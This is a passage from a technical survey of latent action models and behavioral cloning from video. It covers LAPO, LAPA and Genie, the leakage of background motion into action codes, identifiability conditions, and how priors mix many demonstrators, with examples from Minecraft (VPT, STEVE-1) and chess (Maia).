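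On a real robot arm, LAPA succeeded 50.1% of the time after pretraining on a large collection of robot videos without their action labels. OpenVLA, a model of similar size pretrained with those labels, succeeded 43.9% of the time, though the two have different base models, which may explain part of the gap. In a fairer comparison, with the same base model and a smaller collection, the success rate was 36.8% with latent actions and 32.6% with true actions. Ye and colleagues suspect that true labels tie a model to the arm that produced them, making the model harder to transfer to another arm. Tharwat, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling*, also found that pretraining on latent actions could outperform pretraining on true robot actions.

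LAPA pretrained only on videos of people handling everyday objects scored 34.0%, compared with 30.8% for OpenVLA pretrained on the smaller robot collection. Each score comes from 54 trials, so the difference is about two trials and could be due to chance. But LAPA's score is well above the 21.2% its base model got without pretraining, so the human videos did help. LAPA reached for the right object more often than OpenVLA did, but it was weaker at grasping and tended to close the gripper too early.

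Latent codes can represent decisions as well as movements. In *VideoWorld*, Ren, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a model on videos of Go games, using codes that summarize how the board changes over several moves. The model reached the level of a 5-dan professional without search or reward. The skill in those videos came largely from the Go program KataGo, which had either played the games or supplied the best move for each position.

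### Pixels or features

By 2026 researchers had proposed many variants of LAPO, usually testing each on its own data. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (Bu, Hu et al., 2026) compared 41 designs on the same simulated robot tasks. Among seven ways of obtaining codes, the original LAPO, trained on raw frames, had the highest average success rate, at 73.3%.

A much simpler method came close, scoring 72.8%. It passes both frames through DINO, a pretrained image model, subtracts one set of features from the other and compresses the result. The same method with raw pixels scored 69.7%, and codes based on optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves, scored only about 64%. Pretrained features improve the simple method, but LAPO does just as well without them.

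Features can also lose the small movements that a code should capture. Bruce and colleagues tried giving Genie's latent action model compressed frames instead of pixels. They measured how much the codes controlled the generated video by checking how much worse the video predictions became with random codes. The codes learned from pixels had more control in both platform games and robot videos.

In *GeoLAM*, Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave the LAM features from a model trained to estimate depth and varied what it had to rebuild. The average error in reading robot movements from its codes was 0.49 when it rebuilt only those features and 0.46 when it rebuilt the picture. The error fell to 0.29 when the codes also had to predict how points and surfaces in the scene move in three dimensions, as estimated by another pretrained model.

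### Discrete or continuous codes

A code doesn't have to come from a codebook to be narrow. *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey of robot learning from video, points out that designers can limit a code's capacity in several ways. For example, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Prior, Two Dynamics*, use 32 continuous numbers with random noise added. Their loss includes the penalty

β KL( q(z | frames) ‖ N(0, I) ),

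where q is the distribution of the code given the frames and N(0, I) is a fixed bell-shaped distribution that doesn't depend on the frames. The more a code reveals about the frames, the further q has to depart from this distribution and the larger the penalty becomes.

Bu and colleagues found that discrete and continuous codes all led to about 91% success on a standard set of tasks. Discrete codes did better when the robot started from unfamiliar positions, at 51.7% compared with 43% to 47%, but slightly worse on two-armed tasks. Codebook size can matter more. When Hsu and Stone (2026) varied it on two simulated tasks in *ELA*, success was 47% with 625 entries, 83% with 6,561 and 57% with 16,807.

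Continuous codes can bring back the averaging problem that Edwards and colleagues avoided in their predicted frames. If two equally common moves have the codes −1 and +1, a policy trained on squared error, like LAPO's, predicts 0, which matches neither move. A policy that assigns a probability to each discrete code, as Genie's and LAPA's do, can represent both moves.

Lyu, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *LAFP*, keep the choices apart with flow matching. During training they blend a random vector z₀ with the correct code,

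z^τ = (1 − τ) z₀ + τ zₜ,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the code itself). The policy learns to recover zₜ from the blend, τ and the current frame. When the agent plays, it starts from fresh noise and reaches a code in three steps. Some starting points lead to "left" and others to "right".

If the recorded player went left but the policy samples the code for "right", training the decoder on that pair teaches it the wrong button. Lyu and colleagues therefore start the sampling partway toward the correct code while they train the decoder.

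Across the 16 Procgen games, their agents succeeded 62.6% of the time, compared with 53.9% for agents whose policies were trained with squared error. In Miner, a digging game, success rose from 31.8% to 87.0%. Both methods used action labels for about a tenth of the steps, so neither learned from video alone, and the demonstrators were again trained agents rather than people. But the averaging problem should apply at least as strongly to people, who often choose differently in the same situation, so a prior that averages their choices can produce an action none of them took.

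### Learning the codes and the policy together

LAPO fixes its codes before the policy starts to learn. A code may then be good for rebuilding frames but hard to predict from the current frame, or too vague to turn into precise movements. Hsu and Stone's system, ELA, trains the LAM, the policy and the action decoder together. If the policy's errors can reshape the codes directly, the codes collapse toward a single constant code, because that is the easiest to predict. Hsu and Stone instead update the LAM and the policy in turns, and tie both to features from a pretrained image model. Without this tie, success on a subset of tasks fell from 83% to 45%.

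ELA was trained on ten labeled robot demonstrations and 40 unlabeled human videos for each of five kitchen tasks. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 48% for the same type of policy trained only on the labeled demonstrations. The human videos didn't help with opening an oven door, which requires very precise movement.

A small new policy built on LAPA's published inverse model reached only 26%. LAPA itself fine-tunes a far larger policy, so this result doesn't test LAPA as designed. However, an improved version of LAPA's inverse model, trained on the same data as ELA, reached only 33%, so ELA's more relevant training videos don't explain most of its advantage.

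### Pretrained video models and human video for robots

A model that can generate realistic video has already learned a lot about how scenes change. Jiang and colleagues start both halves of their LAM, O²LaF, from one such generator. Video generators learn by removing noise from frames, which gives the forward model another way to predict the next frame without using the code. If that frame has only a little noise, the model can clean it up. Jiang and colleagues therefore train mostly with heavy noise.

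A simple linear readout of the codes, fitted to 50 labeled first-person videos, got all four camera controls right 88% of the time. The figure was 39% when the generator was left unchanged and only a small output layer was trained for the codes. What the generator had learned was useful, but it needed adapting to the new task.

Replacing the generator in the inverse model with V-JEPA2, a video model trained to predict features, made the camera controls slightly easier to read from the codes. But the codes then also contained the colors of the original scene, which leaked into new scenes when Jiang and colleagues reused the codes. A test that checks only whether actions can be read from the codes would have missed this.

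O²LaF also learned codes from training videos that showed people using their hands but no robots. A linear readout from these codes explained 28% of the variation in a humanoid robot's wrist movements, compared with 15% for an earlier system trained on a larger collection of human video. Some of what the codes capture about human hands therefore also applies to robot arms, although most of the variation in wrist movement remains unexplained.

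Xie and colleagues then controlled a robot with codes learned entirely from nearly 20,000 hours of human video. They used labeled robot demonstrations to train a policy to predict both these codes and the robot's real movements. After 100 demonstrations of putting a bowl on a plate, the policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, the same as a similar system without latent actions. With an unfamiliar bowl or a changed background, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and the other system in 13. The difference is promising, but it comes from a single task and few trials.

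*Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns latent actions from web video on a larger scale, and its robot can adapt to a new task from 10 to 15 demonstrations. The system also changes the video model, the planner and the way the robot is controlled, so the latent actions may explain only part of this result.

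## Do latent actions capture what the person did?

A latent action model encodes the changes between two frames that can't be predicted from the first. In simple games and tidy robot videos, the player or robot causes nearly all of these changes, but a video of someone in a park also contains swaying trees, passing dogs and a shaking camera. Changes that the demonstrator's actions didn't cause are called exogenous, and the usual training objective doesn't separate them from the rest.

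What counts as exogenous depends on whose actions the code should capture. Camera shake in a phone video is exogenous, but camera movement in Minecraft is not, because the player controls it with the mouse.

### A model simple enough to solve

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, replaced the neural networks of a latent action model with matrices, so that they could work out exactly what training produces. They write the next frame as

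o′ = o + q + ε,

where o is the current frame as a list of numbers, q is the change the action caused, and ε is all other change. The inverse model computes the code z = Co + Do′, and the forward model predicts ô′ = Ao + Bz. Training chooses the matrices A, B, C and D to minimize the average squared error. Substituting one equation into the other gives

o′ − ô′ = (I − A − BC − BD) o + (I − BD)(q + ε),

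where I is the identity matrix. A can take any value, so it can always cancel the term in o. If q + ε is uncorrelated with o, the loss becomes

L = E‖(I − BD)(q + ε)‖².

The code has far fewer dimensions than the frame, so BD can preserve only a few directions of change. The loss is lowest when those are the directions in which q + ε varies most. This is principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data. Because q and ε appear only as a sum, training cannot favor one over the other.

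Suppose a video shows a hand whose motion has variance 1 and a swaying tree whose motion has variance 4, and the model's code is a single number. The model codes the tree, because that leaves an average error of 1, while coding the hand would leave an error of 4. A code of two numbers brings the error to zero but contains both motions, so no code size captures the hand alone. If the tree's variance were 0.25, a single number would capture the hand, and the model would have recovered the action without any labels.

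Variance measures how much of the picture changes, which can have little to do with how important the change is. For example, a video advertisement playing beside a document changes far more pixels than typing a single letter does.

Sensor noise that is equally strong in all directions is harmless, because it raises the error without changing which directions vary most. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, noise half as strong as the signal made almost no difference. Noise concentrated in a few directions, such as another person's movements, causes the damage.

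The derivation assumes that the demonstrator's actions are unrelated to what is on the screen, which is rarely true of people. A driver, for example, turns the wheel to follow the road, with a slight random wobble. The forward model receives a picture of the road, so it can predict the turn without the code, and the code only has to carry the wobble. In the simulations, the more predictable the demonstrator was, the less information the code contained about the action. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on more random, exploratory behavior. That suits a behavior prior poorly, because much of what it should copy is what people do reliably. An action decoder that receives the frame as well as the code could recover these habits, but it would have to learn them from labeled data.

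The code can also contain part of the current scene, since the forward model can subtract it out. The same action may then get different codes in different places. One remedy is to give the inverse and forward models different random crops of the frames. In the linear version of this, the best code depends only on q + ε, so it no longer contains the scene but still contains the noise.

### Leakage from the next frame

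*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) divides the world into a state that the agent controls and an exogenous state that evolves by itself. The paper proves that if the exogenous state adds noise in every direction of the observation, the code that minimizes the linear model's error always depends on the next exogenous state. This happens because the forward model has to predict any new background, and the code is its only source of information about it. Researchers call this future leakage, and it means that the code partly describes the next frame instead of only what the person did.

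Lee and colleagues looked for leakage in LAPA, the robot system that describes each change with four discrete codes. They used robot videos in two versions, the original and a copy in which software had replaced the robot arm with a different arm making the same movement. They gave LAPA's inverse model the original current frame and the altered next frame, then gave the forward model the original current frame and the resulting code. The forward model drew something closer to the altered arm, whereas a code that described only the movement would have led it to draw the original arm in its new position.

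Similarity between images is measured here in decibels (dB), where higher is closer. The prediction was about 4 dB closer to the altered next frame than to the true one, which means a squared error roughly 2.5 times smaller. Its similarity to the true frame was 7.3 dB lower than LAPA's normal predictions achieve. Its similarity to the altered frame was 1.9 dB lower than LAPA achieves when both frames show the altered arm. LAPA is already 1.4 dB less accurate on altered videos, so the second figure is equivalent to 3.3 dB below its normal accuracy.

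The test replaces a robot's arm between two frames, which doesn't happen in real video. It therefore shows that LAPA's codes can encode the appearance of the next frame, but not how much of it they encode in ordinary use.

### From matrices to deep networks

Real latent action models use deep networks and often discrete codes, and changes in real video aren't simply additive. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a small neural model on a 4 × 4 grid, where a square moved through the top three rows while random pixels flickered in the bottom row. As the linear analysis predicts, when the flicker grew brighter, the codes contained more of it, and the same move got increasingly different codes.

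Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*. They used simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker and a running cheetah, with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changing body colors. A policy cloned from the true actions still performed the tasks well. But LAPO, the standard latent action model, did worse than a policy cloned from only the few labeled recordings used to train LAPO's decoder.

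Schmidt and Jiang narrowed LAPO's code so that it would hold only the action. Nikulin and colleagues argue that when videos contain distractors, a narrow code may leave out the action instead, because the noise can explain more of the picture than the action does. When they removed the quantization, the codes became much more informative about actions in clean videos, but only slightly more so in videos with distractors. The improvement in clean videos conflicts with Schmidt and Jiang's finding that quantization helps, possibly because Schmidt and Jiang's games use discrete buttons, while the bodies in Nikulin and colleagues' videos move by continuous forces.

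Nikulin and colleagues then modified LAPO in four ways:

- They widened the code from 128 numbers to 8,192.
- They trained the inverse model on pairs of frames up to ten steps apart.
- They had the forward model predict learned features instead of pixels.
- They randomly shifted, rotated and distorted the training images.

Together these changes reduced the error in reading the true actions from the codes by a factor of eight, but the resulting model, LAOM, produced policies at best twice as good as LAPO's. A very wide code contains the action along with almost everything else that happened, and the policy has to learn to predict all of it.

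Labels helped much more. Developers need some labeled recordings for the action decoder anyway, so Nikulin and colleagues also used them earlier, to train LAOM to predict the true action from its codes wherever that action was known. With labels for 2.5% of the data, this improved performance 4.3-fold on average, to 44% of the performance of a policy cloned from fully labeled data. It also made smaller codes practical. Cutting the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with labels and by 63% without them. On backgrounds absent from the training data, LAOM trained with labels predicted actions more accurately than an inverse dynamics model trained on the same labels.

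The linear model overstates how much a few labels help. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, labels for 1% of the data were enough for the code to capture the action despite strong noise. In the deep models, labels for 2.5% of the data gave less than half the performance of full labels. When the unlabeled videos showed three kinds of body and the labels came from a fourth, the labels still improved LAOM considerably, but it did no better than a policy cloned from the labeled recordings alone. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to combine videos of people with a few labeled robot recordings.

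Fu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* that a deep, powerful forward model can also be accurate while making little use of the code, because it can often guess the next frame from the current one. Their own model, ACT-LAM, mixes the action into every layer of the forward model. It reconstructed frames less accurately than a plain model they trained for comparison, but it was better at planning robot movements. Its success rate was 49% of the rate achieved by planning with a perfect simulator, compared with 41% for the best earlier model they tested. Schmidt and Jiang also found, in their tests without quantization, that more accurate reconstruction did not make a model more useful.

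The linear analysis predicts the kind of failure well, since large irrelevant changes also crowd out actions in deep models. But it is a poor guide to how many labels or how wide a code a real system needs.

### Keeping the background out

Lee and colleagues define the amount of exogenous noise as how often the exogenous state changes multiplied by how much the model's representation of the scene changes when it does. Developers who use web video have little control over how often trees sway, but they can choose features that change less when they do. DINOv2, a pretrained image model, often provides such features.

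They trained LAPA's latent action model from scratch on real robot videos and compared DINOv2 features with two other remedies. One trained the codes to predict true actions. The other inferred the code from one version of a scene and used it to reconstruct another version, with the same movement but a different-looking robot. A code that describes the original robot's appearance doesn't help with that reconstruction.

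All three remedies stopped the leakage in the frame-swap test, but they differed widely in how well a linear readout could recover the arm's movement from the codes. The readout's error, where 1 is no better than always guessing the average, was 0.42 without any remedy, 0.36 with paired scenes, 0.32 with DINOv2 and 0.12 with action labels. A code with no measurable leakage can therefore still capture the action poorly. Paired scenes are also hard to find on the web, because people rarely film the same movement twice in different surroundings.

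Another remedy is to tell the model where to look. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, use a pretrained segmentation model to outline the agent, and count the forward model's errors only inside the outline:

L = ‖M ⊙ (ô′ − o′)‖² / ‖M‖₁,

where M is 1 for the agent's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. In the example with the hand and the tree, the tree disappears from the loss, so a single number is free to code the hand.

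MaskLAM raised performance on simulated bodies with distractors from 8% of the expert's score to 36%, while LAOM with action labels reached 57%. On tasks with a simulated robot arm, MaskLAM reached 83% of the expert's success rate, slightly above the 78% for LAOM with labels. The masks don't need to be precise, since shrinking or expanding them by up to three pixels still left MaskLAM's codes more accurate than LAPO's.

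Masking relies on the agent's actions showing up mainly on the agent's own body. That works for a robot arm in front of a busy background, but not for a lot of what people do on a computer. In a first-person game, moving the mouse shifts the whole scene, and the visible part of the player's body moves least. In a word processor, a keypress changes the text, and there is no body to mask.

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, avoid masks by compressing each frame into a short list of numbers, the agent state, and learning codes for how this state changes. In their test on a hopping robot, compression alone did worse than LAOM because the state could store the scenery. They therefore also train the state to match its own frame better than nearby frames of the same video. Scenery that appears in all of these frames doesn't help tell them apart,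 but the agent's changing posture does. The match can be anywhere in the picture, so a background object that only slides sideways doesn't help much either.

Xie and colleagues measured how much of a code comes from the background by freezing either the background's motion or the agent's and recording how much the code changed. The table shows these results alongside the performance of policies whose decoders were trained on 32 labeled recordings. Both columns are averages over four simulated bodies, and higher scores are better.

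| Method | Background's share of the code's response | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 76% | 0.10 |
| LAOM | 40% | 0.18 |
| MaskLAM | 19% | 0.21 |
| Agent states | 9% | 0.37 |
| LAOM, codes trained with 128,000 action labels | 25% | 0.41 |

Agent states came close to the version of LAOM trained with labels, without using any labels to learn the codes. The labeled LAOM scored almost twice as high as MaskLAM even though more of its response came from the background, so removing the background doesn't guarantee that what remains describes the action well.

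On six collections of real robot video, the agent-state method also recovered robot movements better than the model it was built on. It was still poor at recovering wrist rotations and gripper commands, which change the picture only slightly or ambiguously. These small actions can determine whether a task succeeds, as a mouse click can on a computer. If a video shows two people, nothing in the method determines which person's posture it should encode.

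### When does video determine the action?

Better training can't recover what the person did if the videos don't contain enough information to determine it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. Latent actions would be identifiable if unlimited video determined them, apart from their names.

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, asks three things of a code. An action taken in a given situation should always get the same code, its code should be the same in every situation, and different actions should get different codes. He proves that a version of LAPO, with an added penalty for uncertainty in the inverse model, meets all three requirements if the following conditions hold:

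- For any given action, a small change in the current frame makes only a small change in the next one.
- Different actions always lead to different next frames.
- The situations in which people take a given action form one connected region.
- For any two actions, there are situations in which people might take either.

The proof also assumes a limited set of distinct actions, at least as many codes as actions, and a world without randomness.

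These conditions explain some of the failures in simple games. When a character moves along a row of numbered squares, the same code can mean "stay" on one square and "left" on the next, because the squares are separate points. If the character could stand anywhere along a line, the code would have to switch meaning abruptly at some point, which the proof rules out. If people always go left in one region and right in another, the forward model can predict the direction from the location, so both moves can share a code. If the demonstrator is perfectly predictable, like a driver who never wobbles, one code is enough for every action. Pushing against a wall violates the condition that different actions look different.

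Because the proof excludes randomness, it also excludes exogenous change. It helps explain why discrete codes work well in clean games, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work for the video in the park.

### Telling choice from chance by comparing people

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a video in which a television keeps changing channels. Either the television is broken or someone out of view has a remote control, and a viewer can't tell which from the video alone.

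Even if someone is acting, the effects of their actions can remain unclear. Suppose that from some starting picture, the next picture is A half the time and B half the time. There could be two equally common actions, one always leading to A and the other to B. Or the first action could lead to A three-quarters of the time, and the second to B three-quarters of the time. Both explanations fit the video perfectly, and more footage of the same person won't distinguish them.

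Schur shows that footage of different people can. If the channel changes equally often whoever is watching, the television is the likely cause. If it changes in 10% of minutes for one viewer and 60% for another, and their televisions are identical, the viewers must be doing something. For demonstrator e, the probability of the next observation is

p(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ p(o′ | o, a) πₑ(a | o).

Each action has the same effect, p(o′ | o, a), for everyone, and only the policies πₑ differ. Among the explanations that fit the data, Schur's method picks the one in which the actions' effects differ as little as possible. He proves that if the demonstrators are diverse enough, this recovers the true effects and each person's policy, up to the names of the actions. If the effects also vary smoothly across situations, the names stay consistent, and a few labeled examples can supply them.

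The diversity requirement is demanding. With only the two viewers above, the method would recover one action that changes the channel 10% of the time and another that changes it 60% of the time. Recovering "press the button" and "leave it alone" requires one viewer who always presses the button in that situation and one who never does. With more actions, no demonstrator has to be quite so consistent, but there must be at least as many demonstrators as actions, and their habits must differ widely.

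Web videos usually name the channel that posted them, so developers often have a rough label for who is acting. The method also assumes that a person's identity affects the next frame only through their actions, which is harder to satisfy. Players' mouse sensitivities, graphics settings and cameras also differ, and the method could treat these differences in equipment as differences in choice.

### What the policy learns from a mixed code

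Suppose each code z records both the person's action a and some event e around them. A policy trained to predict the codes learns

π(z | o) = p(a | o) p(e | o, a).

A prior over latent actions predicts what the person will do and also what will happen around them. In soccer videos, one latent action might mean "shoot, and the goalkeeper dives left" and another "shoot, and the goalkeeper dives right". An agent that picks one of these latent actions also picks the direction of the goalkeeper's dive, although it controls only the shot.

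This does no harm if the action decoder can ignore the event. The decoder then maps both codes to the same shot, and the agent shoots as often as people did. The decoder can ignore the event only if the code keeps the action and the event distinct, and if the decoder's labeled examples cover enough combinations of the two.

An agent can copy a behavior without the reason for it when a single code covers both an event and the person's response. Suppose that in videos of pedestrians, with half a second between frames, people step back whenever a car turns into the street. The car's arrival and the step back always occur together, so they can share a code. The policy learns how often this code follows a picture of an empty street and samples it at that rate. The agent then steps back about as often as people did, but when no car is coming.

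If the code leaves out the action altogether, as in the example of the hand and the tree, the policy can learn to predict the tree very well, but the decoder can only output the average movement of the hand.

Whether latent actions capture what the person did affects how much developers can conclude from a policy that predicts codes accurately. If every code corresponds to exactly one real action, the KL divergence between the agent's actions and people's can't be larger than the divergence between their codes, so a good match in codes guarantees a good match in actions. If the codes omit part of the action, the agent can match people's codes perfectly and still act differently from them.

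## Whose behavior does a prior trained on many people represent?

Web video shows thousands of people, and behavioral cloning fits one policy to all of them. With enough data and a large enough network, the policy learns how often each action follows each history in the recordings, whoever took it. If h is everything the agent has observed so far and πₑ is the policy of demonstrator e, the result is a mixture:

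π(a | h) = Σₑ p(e | h) πₑ(a | h).

A prior trained on many people gives each action the average of the demonstrators' own probabilities of taking it, weighted by how likely each demonstrator is to be the one with that history. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) gives the same formula with the current state in place of the history.

At the start, the weight p(e) is the demonstrator's share of the footage, so someone who uploads a thousand hours counts a thousand times as much as someone who uploads one. If the game responds to everyone in the same way, each visible action then changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

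p(e | h) ∝ p(e) ∏ₖ πₑ(aₖ | hₖ).

Suppose experts supply 10% of the footage and beginners the rest. Experts pick the right tool before digging 80% of the time, and beginners 20% of the time. After one correct choice, the probability that the player is an expert rises from 10% to 31%. After two it is 64%, and after three it is 88%. The network has no list of people and doesn't need to do this calculation explicitly, but it must predict as if it did to reach the lowest possible loss.

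The same applies to intentions, because e can stand for a goal as well as a person. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses one hidden variable for the task and the expert's intentions. Chess offers some evidence that history helps. In *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to predict human moves was substantially more accurate when it received the previous seven positions as well as the current one. Under the rules of chess, those earlier positions hardly ever affect which move is best, but they can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses.

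### The fork

Suppose players reach a fork with a wall between the two paths, where half go left and half go right. As with latent codes, a policy trained on squared error predicts the average, so it walks into the wall, which no player did. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simulated claw machine, where such a policy can aim at the gap between two toys. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps, aimed at one toy or the other.

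A policy that assigns a probability to each direction avoids averaging them, but it can still get stuck if it has no memory. Suppose the screen looks the same until the agent is ten steps to one side. The policy then chooses left or right afresh in every frame, with even odds, and moves back and forth in front of the wall for 100 frames on average. That is five seconds in Minecraft, while a player who keeps going one way needs half a second.

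A policy with memory chooses its first step at random, say to the left. Only players who were heading left took that step, so the policy bases its next step on those players alone and goes left again. Over many games, the agent goes left half the time, matching the players as a group.

This generalizes. Multiplying the policy's probabilities over a whole game makes the changing weights cancel, leaving

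Σₑ p(e) ∏ₜ πₑ(aₜ | hₜ).

An ideal clone with complete memory therefore behaves as if it picked one demonstrator at random at the start of each game and copied that person throughout. Real clones fall short of this. VPT's policy has a six-second memory, so it might start a shelter in one player's style and finish it in another's. No single person plays that way, even though each action could be one that somebody took.

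The result also requires that the demonstrators knew nothing the agent can't observe. In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one box contains a prize and another a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A clone without this knowledge picks a box at random. In its training data, the chosen box always held the prize, so after picking either box the clone predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. At the fork, the agent can treat its own step as evidence without harm, because the choice of path reveals nothing about the world. Doing so can cause harm when the player in a video walked straight to a hidden chest because they had played the level before.

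The remedy is for the agent to treat the effects of its actions, but not the actions themselves, as evidence about hidden facts. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the agent estimates the hidden facts, updates that estimate as it acts, and imitates what an expert would do if the estimate were correct.

Common tests can miss it when a policy fails to reproduce the variety in people's choices. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, found that standard robot simulation benchmarks contain few situations with several distinct good actions, and that policies that predict a single action remained competitive on them. They also show that even methods like diffusion struggle with widely separated choices. If the output changes only gradually as the random input changes, some inputs must produce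 actions in between, which at the fork would lead into the wall. A more direct test is to draw many actions in the same situation and check how many of the demonstrator's strategies appear, as *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) does with 1,000 draws.

### Who is in the videos

Baker and colleagues' search phrases, such as "minecraft survival for noobs", were nearly all in English. Searches for beginners' videos also return many tutorials by experienced players. The team rejected videos whose titles or descriptions mentioned consoles, the mobile edition, time-lapse or multiplayer. Excluding multiplayer makes sense for an agent that will play alone, but it removes most of the footage of people interacting with one another. The filter for clean frames removed footage showing channel logos, subscribe buttons or players' faces, so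 it probably reduced the share of professional streamers.

Web videos show only people who chose to record and upload their games. They could edit out the waiting, wrong turns and failed attempts, and some may have played differently because they expected an audience. Other collections are selective in other ways. Choi and colleagues used long videos with permissive licenses from twenty games, and Magne and colleagues used only videos with a controller display.

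Developers can reweight the training data to change how much each group of people influences the prior. Monroe and colleagues took their data from the chess site Lichess, where most games are between players of middling skill, so they resampled the games to give every skill level equal weight. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) analyzes how a cloned robot policy becomes biased when some behaviors have more data than others. Equal weighting is still a choice about whom to represent, and reweighting cannot add people who never uploaded anything.

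VPT offers a rare comparison between two groups of players. As its main policy trained on web video, the policy's loss on held-out web video kept falling, but its loss on the contractors' recordings, which it didn't train on, began to rise after 7 of the 30 passes through the data. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have played differently or that their recordings may have looked different.

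Some evidence supports the second explanation. The contractors' software fixed the game's brightness at its default, whereas many web videos use a brighter setting. Larger models fit the web videos better but predicted contractors' actions less well. After a few steps of further training on recordings of contractors building houses, all the models improved quickly on the other contractor recordings, and the largest did best. The team suspects that the large models had focused too much on visual quirks of web video. But the house recordings also show contractors' habits, so the quick improvement doesn't rule out a difference in play. The labels also differ, since the web loss uses the IDM's guesses and the contractor loss uses true actions. Despite the rise in contractor loss, the agent's crafting and collecting showed no notable decline.

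### Selecting with narrower data

Further cloning on a narrower set of recordings gives more weight to the people, or the moments, in that set. Baker and colleagues tried this with two sets.

The first dataset was about 3,000 hours from the web collection, made up of the opening five minutes of videos whose descriptions suggested a new game, with phrases such as "from scratch". After training on it, the policy made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and collected 4.3 times as many logs. It already had these skills, and it showed no new behaviors.

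The second was about 420 hours of play by contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house. Many of them began by making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools. The policy now made 213 times as many crafting tables, and it made wooden and stone tools for the first time.

Selection probably explains much of this, because players in the web videos also made tools, and a policy trained from scratch on the house recordings did far worse. But the house recordings also had true action labels and the same graphics as the test games, so they differed from the web videos in more than content. The fine-tuned policy didn't behave like a typical player either. It made about 40 crafting tables per hour-long game (213 times the original policy's 0.19), while contractors playing normally made 5.4.

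Some methods remove unwanted parts of the mixture. *Behavior Uncloning* (2026) edits a cloned policy to keep only chosen strategies, but it needs demonstrations labeled by strategy. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) needs no labels for expertise. It treats each demonstrator's data as a blend of optimal and suboptimal behavior, with only the proportions differing between people, and tries to recover the optimal part. This approach suits tasks with an agreed goal, but it fits less well when people want different things, because one person's mistake may be what another intended.

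### Selecting with a goal

Conditioning gives the policy an extra input that selects which part of the mixture to use. Baker and colleagues conditioned on the players' own commentary, using 17,000 hours of captioned video. An agent given the sentence "I'm going to collect seeds" collected more seeds. But when the text specified a wooden pickaxe and the agent had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one, as most players would.

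In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues made VPT much easier to direct, using about $60 of computing. They picked random later moments in recorded games as goals and trained the policy to predict the actions that led up to each one. They represented each goal with a clip of under a second, encoded by a model that matches Minecraft video with text. A separate small model translates written instructions into the same encoding.

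The policy still often ignored its instructions and fell back on its usual behavior. Lifshitz and colleagues therefore amplified the difference the goal makes. For goal z and strength λ, the probabilities become

π_λ(a | h, z) ∝ π(a | h, z) · [π(a | h, z) / π(a | h)]^λ.

Suppose people dig in 10% of frames of a certain kind, and in 20% when they want dirt. With λ = 6, an agent asked for dirt would dig in 97% of them. Performance peaked at λ between about 5 and 7, where the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as with λ = 0. When asked for dirt, it collected 75 times as much dirt as VPT did without instructions.

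At λ = 0, the goal selects a part of the mixture. At higher settings, the agent exaggerates what distinguishes that part and can behave in ways that nobody in the data did. Pearce and colleagues found that a similar technique could harm plain imitation. Amplifying the effect of the current observation led the policy to favor less common behavior and perform worse. It is also harder to say whose behavior STEVE-1 represents because over a quarter of its training frames came from games played by VPT agents.

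### Selecting with a skill level

Chess shows how well conditioning can work when the data include a good measure of skill. Online players have ratings, from roughly 500 for weak players to 3,000 for the strongest. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young et al. (2020) trained nine models called Maia, each on games from a narrow rating band. Each model was best at predicting the moves of players rated near its own band.

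In the same study, weakening the chess engine Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it could search didn't have this effect. The weaker versions didn't match weaker players especially well, and the strongest version predicted players of almost every level better than the others did. Weak players' errors follow human patterns that a handicapped engine doesn't reproduce.

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate models with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 turns a rating k into a blend of two learned vectors,

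eₖ = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

A player rated 1,500 is represented as 70% "weak" and 30% "strong". The scale runs up to 5,000, so a user can also request moves at a rating of 4,000, even though no person has that rating.

Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves on a standard test. In *Matilda* (2026), the same model predicted 52.1% of moves by players rated 900 to 1,200 and 61.2% for those rated 2,500 to 2,800. Players with the same rating choose different moves, so even a perfect model would miss many of them. Grouping players by rating narrows the population, but each group is still a mixture. A model can be adapted to one person, but this improves predictions only slightly. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), further training on individual players' games raised Maia-2's accuracy by 0.5% on average, though the paper argues that this measure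 misses much of a player's style. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports a gain of about 1.9 percentage points from just 20 games by a new player.

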